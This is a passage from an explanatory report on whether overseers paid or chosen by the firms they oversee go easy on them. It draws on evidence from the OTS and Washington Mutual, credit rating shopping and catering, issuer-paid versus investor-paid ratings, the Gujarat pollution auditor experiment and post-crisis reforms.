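The best-known evidence that fees led to leniency is a 2007 email in which Reich called Killinger "my largest constituent." Levin suggested only that Washington Mutual's fees "may be" part of the explanation. Reich could have seen Killinger as a constituent because he feared losing the firm, because it had political influence, or because he believed his job was to help the industry. The emails Levin quoted show deference, but no official in them argues for restraint on the grounds that Washington Mutual might leave.

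Two facts count against the fee explanation. The FDIC, which charged Washington Mutual nothing for supervision, also thought a rating of 2 was right until 2008 because, like the OTS, it saw that the risks had not yet turned into losses. Its examiners had seen less than they wanted to, but an agency with no fees at stake evidently also believed that a profitable lender must be sound. The OTS was also willing to confront Washington Mutual, its largest payer, on some subjects. In October 2007 it issued a formal order against the thrift over weak controls on money laundering.

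The late guidance on nontraditional mortgages better fits the idea that the OTS was trying to attract and keep lenders. While regulators were drafting it, OTS officials argued against strong restrictions, citing Washington Mutual's estimate that complying would cut its lending by a third. The agency was protecting its thrifts' business, and a looser rule would also have made its charter more attractive. But an agency that simply sympathized with lenders would have done the same.

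If fear of losing fees drove the OTS, it should have been gentler with large thrifts than with small ones with the same problems, and gentler still with any that were thinking of leaving. An inquiry into one large thrift can't show either pattern. Investigators also chose Washington Mutual because it failed, so its treatment may not have been typical. There is strong evidence that the OTS wanted to attract lenders and that it was too slow with its largest one, but the link between the two is plausible but unproven.

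The OTS was blamed for its banks' failures and abolished. That is about as heavy a penalty as an agency can suffer, yet the prospect of it did not make the OTS stricter in time. Although this is only one case, it counts against the claim by defenders of choice that an agency will hold its standards because it will be blamed when its banks fail. During the boom years, the OTS was collecting regular fees and the penalty must have seemed remote.

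Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, and the agency issued its last orders a year later. The Federal Reserve began supervising the companies that owned thrifts. The OCC's *Integration of National Bank and Federal Savings Association Regulations* records that the OCC took over supervision of federal thrifts. Lenders had one fewer regulator to choose from, but the federal thrift charter survived under the OCC, which Countrywide had left in 2007.

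## Did bond issuers shop for credit ratings, and did the ratings suffer?

An investment bank selling mortgage securities could hire a different rating agency for its next deal, while a large thrift in the same years had to change its charter to leave the OTS. Researchers can also study the effects more systematically than they can with the OTS, because the agencies rated tens of thousands of these securities and their later performance is on record.

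### How the securities worked

A mortgage-backed security passes on the payments from a pool of home loans to investors. The bank that assembles the pool usually divides it into slices called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. In a $100 million pool, the bottom tranche might take the first $5 million of losses, the middle tranche the next $15 million and the top tranche any losses beyond that. If the loans lose $12 million, the bottom tranche is worthless, the middle one loses $7 million and the top one loses nothing. The top tranche can therefore earn an AAA rating even if the loans are risky. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) does the same with a pool of bonds or loans. Before the crisis, that pool often consisted of tranches of mortgage securities.

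*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that 70 to 85 percent of the securities in a typical deal were rated AAA. An agency's main decision is therefore how large the AAA tranche may be. A lenient agency allows a larger one, which leaves fewer lower-ranked securities to absorb losses first but lets the bank sell more of the deal at the lowest yields.

Banks could learn an agency's view of a deal before committing to its rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) describes how a bank proposed a structure, discussed it with the agency's analysts and could tell one agency what another had indicated. If the bank was unhappy with the result, it could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating private. Eric Kolchinsky, a former team manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse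 just one deal, an especially doubtful one. The banker hired another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

### Did securities with only one rating do worse?

Researchers cannot see the ratings that issuers rejected. But an issuer that published only one rating may have rejected a worse one, so if shopping was common, securities with one rating should have performed worse than those with more.

Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches held as collateral by a group of CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. They recorded how many agencies initially rated each tranche and whether it had been downgraded by January 2008.

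| Number of ratings | Share of tranches | Share later downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| One | 6% | 13% |
| Two | 59% | 16% |
| Three | 27% | 22% |

On these raw figures, the tranches with one rating did best. But two thirds of them dated from 2004 and 2005, while more than half of those with two ratings dated from 2006 and 2007, when lending was at its worst. After adjusting for the type of security and its year of issue, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with one rating were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were steeper. The adjustment is sensible, but the result depends heavily on it and is therefore less secure than one already visible in the raw figures.

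Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated 70 percent of the tranches with a single rating, and the tranches that only S&P had rated were the most likely to be downgraded. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made a large AAA tranche easier to justify. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible change of rating, and 14 of those deals had no rating from any other agency. This was probably shopping rather than catering, with issuers choosing the agency that had the most lenient model.

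He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found a similar pattern among mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA. Those with one rating lost more than those with several. The initial yields that investors demanded predicted later losses only for securities with one rating. Investors apparently suspected that some of these ratings were too high.

### Why the agencies agreed on AAA

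Shopping is a less convincing explanation for AAA securities, because few of them had only one rating. In a study by He and colleagues, 93 percent of AAA mortgage-backed securities had two or three AAA ratings, and the agencies agreed 97 percent of the time. Griffin and colleagues also found that, among CDOs, 85 percent of the AAA capital rated by Moody's or S&P was rated by both. When both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other almost always did too.

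This agreement could have an innocent explanation, since a bank can make the top tranche small enough to satisfy the stricter agency, and then both can honestly rate it AAA. To test this, Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57 percent. These assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about a tenth when put into the same model, yet the two agencies typically approved the same size.

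The agencies did this by departing from their own models. When Moody's model allowed 10 percent more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P approved about 7 percent more than its own model supported. Moody's moved less, adding about 3.5 percent when S&P's view of the assets allowed 10 percent more AAA debt than Moody's own.

Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades. If the agencies had overruled their models for good reasons, such as risks the models left out, the CDOs with larger adjustments should have done at least as well as the others. When S&P had considered a CDO's assets riskier than Moody's had, it also downgraded the CDO further later on, and vice versa, so the analysts' original doubts seem to have been justified. These results are the best evidence that agencies catered to issuers, although Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions only approximate how the two agencies influenced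 each other. They add that catering and shopping are hard to separate completely, because an agency has a reason to cater only if the issuer can go elsewhere.

In a larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, the same researchers found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. This seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but the two studies cover different securities, and theirs stops in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Shopping may have mattered more below AAA and catering more at AAA, where, He and colleagues suggest, many investors could not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings. The evidence doesn't fully fit this division, however, because Benmelech and Dlugosz also found more downgrades among AAA tranches with a single rating, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of their two comparisons.

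### Did the best customers get better ratings?

If agencies cater to issuers to keep their business, they should be most generous to the issuers that bring the most. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this using 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency that rated it, from mostly European deals dated 1999 to 2011. For each pairing, they measured how much business the issuer gave that agency in a year. The amounts varied a lot. Bank of America gave S&P 76 percent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland treated the two about equally. Because the same issuer could give different agencies different amounts of business, the researchers could control for anything constant about an issuer, such as its reputation or skill. They also controlled for late payments in the loan pool and the deal's protections against loss.

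They converted each deal's ratings into the extra yield, above a benchmark interest rate, that investors normally demand for such ratings. When an issuer gave an agency one standard deviation more business, this implied extra yield was lower by 41 percent of its average. The effect appeared at all three agencies. It was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as the models of catering predict.

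The direction of cause is less certain. An issuer might give an agency more work because the agency's honest methods happen to suit the issuer's deals, which would be shopping on a larger scale. The increase during the boom fits catering somewhat better, but issuers also had more complicated deals to shop around in those years.

In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) looked at issuers' overall size instead, using privately issued US mortgage securities from 2000 to 2006. Large issuers got AAA ratings on a larger share of each deal than small issuers did, and the gap was widest in 2006. By April 2009, securities sold by large issuers during the boom had fallen in price about 10 percent more than similar securities from small issuers. With controls for fixed differences between issuers, this result held only for securities rated below AAA.

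### What investors noticed

Investors partly saw the problem. During the boom, when the average spread was 147 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), they demanded about 15 basis points more yield from large issuers than from small ones for the same rating. In other years they demanded no extra yield from large issuers. They also demanded yields about 9 percent higher on a security rated below AAA if it had one rating instead of three.

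An extra 15 basis points is worth $1.50 a year on every $1,000 invested. That was little compensation for the losses that followed, although investors in 2005 could not have known how severe the crash would be. They also priced only what they could see, such as the size of the issuer and the number of ratings. Griffin and colleagues found that yields on CDOs did not reflect the agencies' departures from their models, which were much harder for outsiders to observe.

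### Corporate bonds

Companies selling ordinary bonds have less opportunity to shop for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). An issuer cannot hide a disappointing rating by either agency, but it can pay Fitch for a third rating.

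*Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, a survey by Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017), describes a study of these third ratings by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann. The study found that a Fitch rating generally did not lower the yield an issuer had to pay, except when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, which many funds and insurers require. In those cases, the yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points if Fitch rated the bond investment grade. Becker and Milbourn cite this work as evidence against shopping, while Griffin and colleagues cite it as some evidence for it. Both readings are reasonable. The issuer is seeking a better rating, but it benefits mainly because investment rules count that rating, whether or not investors believe it.

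*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found signs of shopping among corporate bond issuers. Evidence that agencies catered to issuers is mixed. Covitz and Harrison examined about 2,000 rating changes between 1997 and 2002. If agencies had delayed downgrades to protect large clients, investors should have marked down those clients' bonds well before the downgrades, but they did so less for large issuers than for small ones. Mählmann, however, found that a company that had been with an agency for 11 years was rated about 0.6 notches higher (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+) than a similar company in its first year, even though it was no safer a borrower. Bae and colleagues conclude from such studies that catering was much more moderate for corporate bonds than for mortgage securities.

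### Did a third agency make ratings worse?

Corporate bonds also provide the main test of whether adding an agency lowers standards. Fitch was a small competitor to Moody's and S&P until it expanded through mergers in 1997 and 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share rose from 17 percent in the late 1990s to 42 percent in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and road transport.

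Becker and Milbourn used these differences to see how ratings by Moody's and S&P changed where Fitch was gaining ground. Three things happened between 1995 and 2006:

- **Ratings rose.** When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, company ratings were higher by the equivalent of one notch for every fifth company. With stricter controls this fell to one in nine.
- **Ratings explained bond yields less well**, so they apparently told investors less about what a bond was worth.
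- **Ratings predicted default less well.** In one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as others to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Shopping cannot easily explain these results, because Moody's and S&P were rating nearly all the bonds anyway. Bonds that Fitch also rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two, the opposite of the pattern across industries. Becker and Milbourn argue instead that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the older agencies put less effort into protecting their reputations. Ratings also rose more for companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

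Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the link. They argue that unobserved features of an industry could both attract Fitch and raise the ratings of companies in it. After controlling for these features, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year, but a change within one industry could still bias their results. Suppose retailers became safer borrowers in ways their accounts did not show, and more of them began to hire Fitch at the same time. Their ratings would rise along with Fitch's share even if no agency had relaxed its standard. Becker and Milbourn partly addressed this problem. They found that Fitch's share was not related to an industry's profitability or its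 demand for debt, and they got similar results when they replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its position in 1995.

A hidden improvement in companies' finances would explain higher ratings, but not why those ratings became worse at predicting default. Becker and Milbourn checked whether default had become harder to predict where Fitch was strong, and found that accounting figures predicted it as well as before. Their case is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for the rise in ratings, which was modest. Bae and coauthors call the question open in the later survey, but Bae also co-wrote the paper that challenged the original result.

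Evidence from other markets is mixed. In insurance, S&P began rating companies that only A. M. Best had rated before. According to the survey, Doherty and colleagues found that S&P applied a stricter standard for an equivalent rating, and that the insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were sounder than others with the same A. M. Best rating. A newcomer could attract business by being strict because strong insurers wanted to distinguish themselves. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the Canadian agency DBRS did, even though DBRS itself appeared relatively lenient. The number of agencies is evidently a poor guide to the effect of competition, which also depends on what the newcomer offers and whether any customers want strict ratings.

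None of these tests directly covers the securities at the centre of the crisis. Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their results to mortgage securities and CDOs, because Fitch was already well established there. Griffin and colleagues show that agencies in that market responded to each other's leniency, but not that two agencies would have done better than three.

### Europe after the crisis

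Since 2013 the European Union has required at least two ratings for structured securities, as part of wider reforms. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018 to see whether investors still seemed to distrust the ratings. Investors treated complete agreement among the agencies as a risk before the reforms but not afterwards, which the researchers take as a sign that catering had declined. An issuer can still get three ratings and publish only two, and signs of shopping persisted, especially for tranches with fewer ratings.

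Agreement between agencies is a crude sign of catering, because honest agencies should often agree. For American mortgage securities, He and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with investors demanding higher yields when agencies disagreed. Investors may also have stopped worrying about agreement without the agencies becoming stricter. Karimov and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the new rules from other changes after the crisis, and many European tranches already had two ratings before the rule required them.

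### How much was due to bad models?

The main rival explanation is that the agencies sincerely underestimated how many mortgages would default together. That error can make a top tranche look much safer than it is. Suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, and each has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, in which case nothing is recovered. The top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a housing slump, and each loan's chance of default is 30 percent in a slump and 5 percent otherwise. The average chance of default is still 10 percent, but the top tranche now loses money about one time in five.

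CDOs made the error worse because they pooled tranches that already depended on it. In the CDOs that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70 percent of the assets were securities backed by home loans, and about three quarters came from 2005 and 2006. A nationwide fall in house prices would hit nearly all of them together, removing the supposed benefit of pooling. Home loans backed 64 percent of the structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008.

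The agencies' record elsewhere also suggests a problem with the models. Issuers paid for corporate ratings too, yet when the agencies downgraded 30 percent of corporate bonds in the recession of 2001 and 2002, the average cut was only 1.8 notches, compared with 5.6 for structured securities in 2008. CDOs of risky corporate bonds had also given an early warning in 2002 and 2003, when they did much worse than their ratings implied.

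Bad models alone cannot explain why agencies approved larger AAA tranches than their own models supported, or why they gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. But these favours were probably too small to account for most of the collapse. Benmelech and Dlugosz estimate that tranches with one rating carried extra risk, which would account for roughly 110 to 140 of the 4,938 downgrades in their sample, or 2 to 3 percent. That estimate leaves out issuers that consulted three agencies and published two ratings, and the data end in January 2008, but shopping would have to be far more common among the other tranches to raise the share much.

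Catering probably contributed more, since it affected the AAA tranches that made up most of each deal, but the difference between the two agencies' assumptions accounted for only about a tenth of the AAA tranche. By June 2009, S&P had cut 80 percent of the CDO tranches it rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 to below investment grade, according to figures in the survey by Bae and colleagues. A slightly smaller AAA tranche would have been safer but probably would not have prevented losses on that scale, because both agencies' assumptions were too optimistic.

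Competition may also have influenced the agencies' models. In 2005 analysts at Wachovia said it was no surprise that S&P led part of the CDO market, given its generous assumption about defaults in different industries. Arturo Cifuentes, one of those analysts, later told the Senate that the method Moody's adopted for mortgage-based CDOs also looked more lenient than its old one, though he called his rough calculation inconclusive. If an agency keeps a lenient model because it brings in business, some of the model's error comes from catering to issuers. That part doesn't show up when an agency's ratings are compared with its own model, so estimates based on such comparisons may understate the effect of competition.

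## Does changing who chooses or who pays the overseer help?

A government that wants more honest audits or ratings can change who picks the overseer, who pays it, whether anyone checks its work, or how much the client must disclose. Most reforms since the financial crisis have not changed who picks or pays the overseer. The strongest evidence on the effects of changing these comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

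### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who should visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and send the results to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

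These safeguards did not produce honest audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them only as a formality.

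In 2009 and 2010, with the regulator's cooperation, the researchers changed the rules for a random half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Each plant in that half had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the two sets of readings matched. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half $1,050.

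Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

| | Plants that chose and paid their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Repeat readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
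| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. At plants that chose their auditors, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just inside the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Under the new rules, the auditors' share fell to 39 percent, but the true figure, based on the repeat readings, was 14 percent.

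Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones, since the same firms knew how to measure pollution and did so when they had a financial incentive.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. However, they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

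The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, however, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts and many remained above the limit. Honest audits reduced pollution only where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in less than 10 percent of cases, compared with more than 70 percent for plants above ten times the limit.

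### Which part of the package worked?

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the researchers introduced them together. The experiment cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat readings, or whether repeat readings would have been enough if plants had still chosen their auditors.

Auditors reported higher pollution at the assigned plants from the first season, a year before the bonuses began, so the bonuses cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at those plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations after drifting down for a year. That suggests the bonuses helped, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise. Tentative evidence suggests that the checks also mattered by themselves. Late in the second year, auditors who had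 recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants outside the new system, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each change would have been weak alone. An auditor whom plants choose still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checks the readings. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor can still take a bribe, and a better-paid auditor can keep the higher fee without visiting the plant. This reasoning is persuasive and counts against reforms that change only one thing, but the experiment did not test it.

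The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves. A permanent scheme would need public funds or a levy on plants, and somebody would have to set the fee and keep it high enough to pay for an honest audit. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked.

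Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second person can measure the same chimney's emissions within days. An overseer who predicts whether a borrower will default in seven years cannot be checked that way. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so the researchers suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings offer a test of changing only who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

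The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern, and using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes in the economy that affected both agencies. More recently, *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) similarly found that Texas towns and other public borrowers that paid more than expected for their ratings received better ones, after allowing for credit risk and the complexity of the bond.

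Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. If S&P had been too harsh before 1974, its ratings could have become both higher and more accurate. One possible reason is that issuers share private information with the agencies they hire. Bush notes in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that charging issuers let agencies assess more of this information. The 1974 switch therefore shows that the payer influences the rating, but not that investors were better served when they paid.

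Modern comparisons mostly involve Egan-Jones, a small American agency that investors pay. One study, reproduced on the agency's own website under *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, found that S&P's rating was most likely to exceed the Egan-Jones rating when S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the company, such as when the company had a new chief executive or had taken much of its past business elsewhere. This is stronger evidence about S&P's incentives than about which agency was right. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the ratings more broadly and found that neither way of paying produced consistently stricter or more accurate ones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, which like S&P charges issuers, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Differences between agencies evidently matter at least as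 much as who pays them.

Investors also have an interest in ratings, since a fund that owns a bond wants the bond's rating to rise and one that has bet against it wants the rating to fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know its clients' positions. *Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020) tested the effect of such knowledge in an experiment and found that participants rating a company for investors leaned towards their clients' positions. The bias was smaller when the company had sophisticated investors likely to scrutinise the rating. Charging investors therefore replaces one conflict of interest with another, though clients with opposite positions may at least bias an agency in different directions.

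An agency that investors pay may do more good competing with issuer-paid agencies than replacing them. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to cover it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers also volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones was rating their company. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite effect on ratings when Fitch, which issuers pay, gained market share from the older agencies. A newcomer that doesn't need issuers' approval can embarrass an established agency, but one competing for the same issuers may lower that agency's standards. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

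### Can an agency that has been lenient become accurate?

Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing an agency's incentive to inflate ratings does not make it able to produce good ones. Lucas worked at Moody's for many years and researched complex securities at UBS, a Swiss bank, before the crisis. His evidence is S&P's behaviour after the market for new subprime mortgage securities collapsed. Banks issued $509 billion of these bonds in 2006 and almost none after the end of 2007, so S&P could no longer win new deals by keeping its ratings high. It also badly needed to repair its reputation.

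Yet S&P's ratings stayed too high. In April 2008 analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of 400 prominent subprime bonds would lose at least some of their principal. S&P still rated a third of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 at AAA. By July the analysts expected 257 bonds to lose everything, and S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade. All 257 eventually did lose everything. Lucas worked for UBS at the time, so he is not a neutral judge of its forecasts, but the later losses were, if anything, worse than it predicted.

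Lucas concludes that only a lack of skill can explain S&P's record. He thinks the agency had forgotten how to analyse credit after decades in which issuers rewarded leniency and regulators guaranteed demand for ratings. He argues that banks would not have punished S&P for downgrades by taking other business away, because they had given up on subprime and still needed S&P's ratings elsewhere. But S&P may have had other reasons to be slow. Each downgrade meant admitting that an earlier rating had been wrong, and it could force investors to sell. Two years is also a short time to change an agency's habits. Lucas gives good reason to doubt that a new payment rule would improve ratings quickly, but his evidence cannot show what it would do over twenty years.

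The auditors in Gujarat improved almost immediately, probably because their task was routine and they already knew how to do it. Rating a security built from thousands of mortgages takes judgment that an agency may have lost or never had. Reformers can expect less from better incentives alone as the work gets harder.

Lucas instead proposes capping an agency's income from issuers' ratings at what it earns from selling credit research to investors. Rating fees are now about 20 times research revenue, so agencies would have to sell far more research or give up most of their rating business. The proposal would reward skill directly, but it would expose agencies to the conflicts of interest that come with being paid by investors, and regulators would have to stop them from relabelling other income as research.

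### Assigning rating agencies

The American proposal closest to the Gujarat scheme would have stopped sellers of structured securities from choosing their rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted for a board, under the SEC, that would assign an agency to give each new security its first rating. The Dodd-Frank Act replaced this plan with a study and left the SEC to decide whether such a system was necessary. The SEC's staff completed the study in December 2012 without recommending a particular system, and the SEC did not create one. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, later sponsored a bill for an assignment board that would also cover corporate bonds, according to Strategic Finance's *Approach to Bond Rating Under Scrutiny*. Assignment was still a proposal when Lucas criticised it in 2023.

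Opponents worried that investors would treat the board's choice as an official endorsement, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Lucas makes the second objection more precisely, arguing that an agency with a fixed income can increase its profit only by spending less on analysis.

Theory gives some support to both sides. In a model by Wang and Xu (2015), agencies report truthfully when a third party pays them. But an honest report can still be wrong if the work behind it was careless, and in Gujarat the repeat readings and bonuses gave auditors a reason to work carefully. A rating board could similarly send more business to agencies with better records. The Senate's version allowed this, so it was not simply a lottery. But the board would have to wait years for enough defaults to compare agencies fairly. It could judge them sooner by how closely they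 agreed with one another or with market prices, but that would reward agencies for copying.

Assigning rating agencies to issuers would also remove the benefits of choice. Issuers could no longer pick an agency that understood an unusual security, and a new agency with a better method could not win clients by persuading them. These losses are small where the work is standard and anyone can check it, as in the Gujarat audits, and larger where the work is specialised.

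### Paying for previews and revealing them

Other reforms left the choice with issuers but tried to make it harder to abuse. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three large rating agencies on mortgage securities. Agencies would charge an investment bank for previewing a deal whether or not the bank hired them, so that a strict agency would still earn something. Lucas points out that banks still chose which agencies previewed a deal, so they could stop asking those they expected to be strict.

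In 2010 the SEC tried to encourage outside checks instead, by requiring that agencies an issuer had not hired be able to see the data behind a structured security. It hoped they would publish unsolicited ratings. According to Lucas, the rule has probably produced none. The agencies can get the data for free, but nobody pays them to analyze it. Relying on rivals as checkers has this weakness, which may explain why Egan-Jones, which has paying subscribers, had an effect where the rule did not.

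Requiring issuers to reveal the ratings they rejected would address shopping more directly. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose preliminary ratings, but it never adopted the rule. In the European Union, agencies must publish a list of the securities that issuers have submitted to them for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer hired another agency, but they need not publish the rating itself. By Sangiorgi and Spatt's reasoning, the list alone could be enough, but only if investors look at it. Issuers can also still seek an informal opinion or avoid agencies they know to be strict. The theoretical paper *Rating Agencies* finds that charging issuers is efficient if they can be made to disclose their ratings, while charging investors is efficient if others cannot use the ratings for free.

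### Two ratings, and a change of agency

The EU's two-rating rule of 2013 requires the issuer of a structured security to get ratings from two agencies, but the issuer still picks both. National authorities enforce the rule. Karimov and colleagues describe compliance as inconsistent, and some securities in their sample had only one rating after 2013.

Their data do show some change. Agencies rating the same security agreed about 85 percent of the time between 2001 and 2007, and about 75 percent between 2014 and 2018. That fits a decline in catering, although a different mix of securities could also explain it. After the reform, investors no longer demanded a higher yield on securities with one rating than on those with two. But yields above the benchmark were still about a quarter lower on securities with three ratings than on similar ones with two. Investors may have suspected that some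 issuers with two ratings had hidden a third, or they may have valued another opinion.

A second rating costs money, which burdens small issuers more, and it helps less if both agencies want the same client's next deal. EU rotation rules address the second problem by limiting how long an issuer can keep an agency. The European Commission first proposed rotation for issuers in general, but the final law applies it only to resecuritisations, which repackage existing structured securities. An agency can rate new resecuritisations backed by the same originator's assets for four years and must then take a break, though small agencies are exempt.

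Rotation reduces the future fees an agency can lose by being strict, and a new agency may notice what the old one overlooked. But each change also discards what the old agency had learned about the issuer, and the issuer still chooses the replacement. Gujarat's original scheme had a similar three-year limit, and most of its auditors' reports were still unreliable. The EU rule covers such a small part of the market that it offers little evidence of whether rotation works.

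Regulators have also tried to reduce the demand for inflated ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, and the SEC was still removing references years later (*Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*). A buyer who no longer needs an AAA label to satisfy a regulator has more reason to care whether the label is accurate. But the regulator then needs another way to measure risk, and banks' own estimates could be just as biased. Private investment rules may also still require ratings.

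### Stopping troubled banks from switching

Bank regulators have restricted the choice of regulator only for banks already in trouble. In July 2009 the federal agencies and state supervisors agreed that a bank should change regulators only for legitimate business reasons, and that no agency should consider an application while serious enforcement action was pending (FFIEC, 2009). A bank that switches should keep its old rating and any corrective programme, and its new regulator should reconsider the rating only after an on-site examination.

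Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act turned part of this guidance into law. A bank generally cannot convert between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or under a memorandum of understanding about a significant supervisory problem. It can still convert if the new regulator submits a plan for fixing the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC said in their *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) that they expected such exceptions to be rare. The old regulator must also warn the new one about any action it is likely to take soon and share the evidence.

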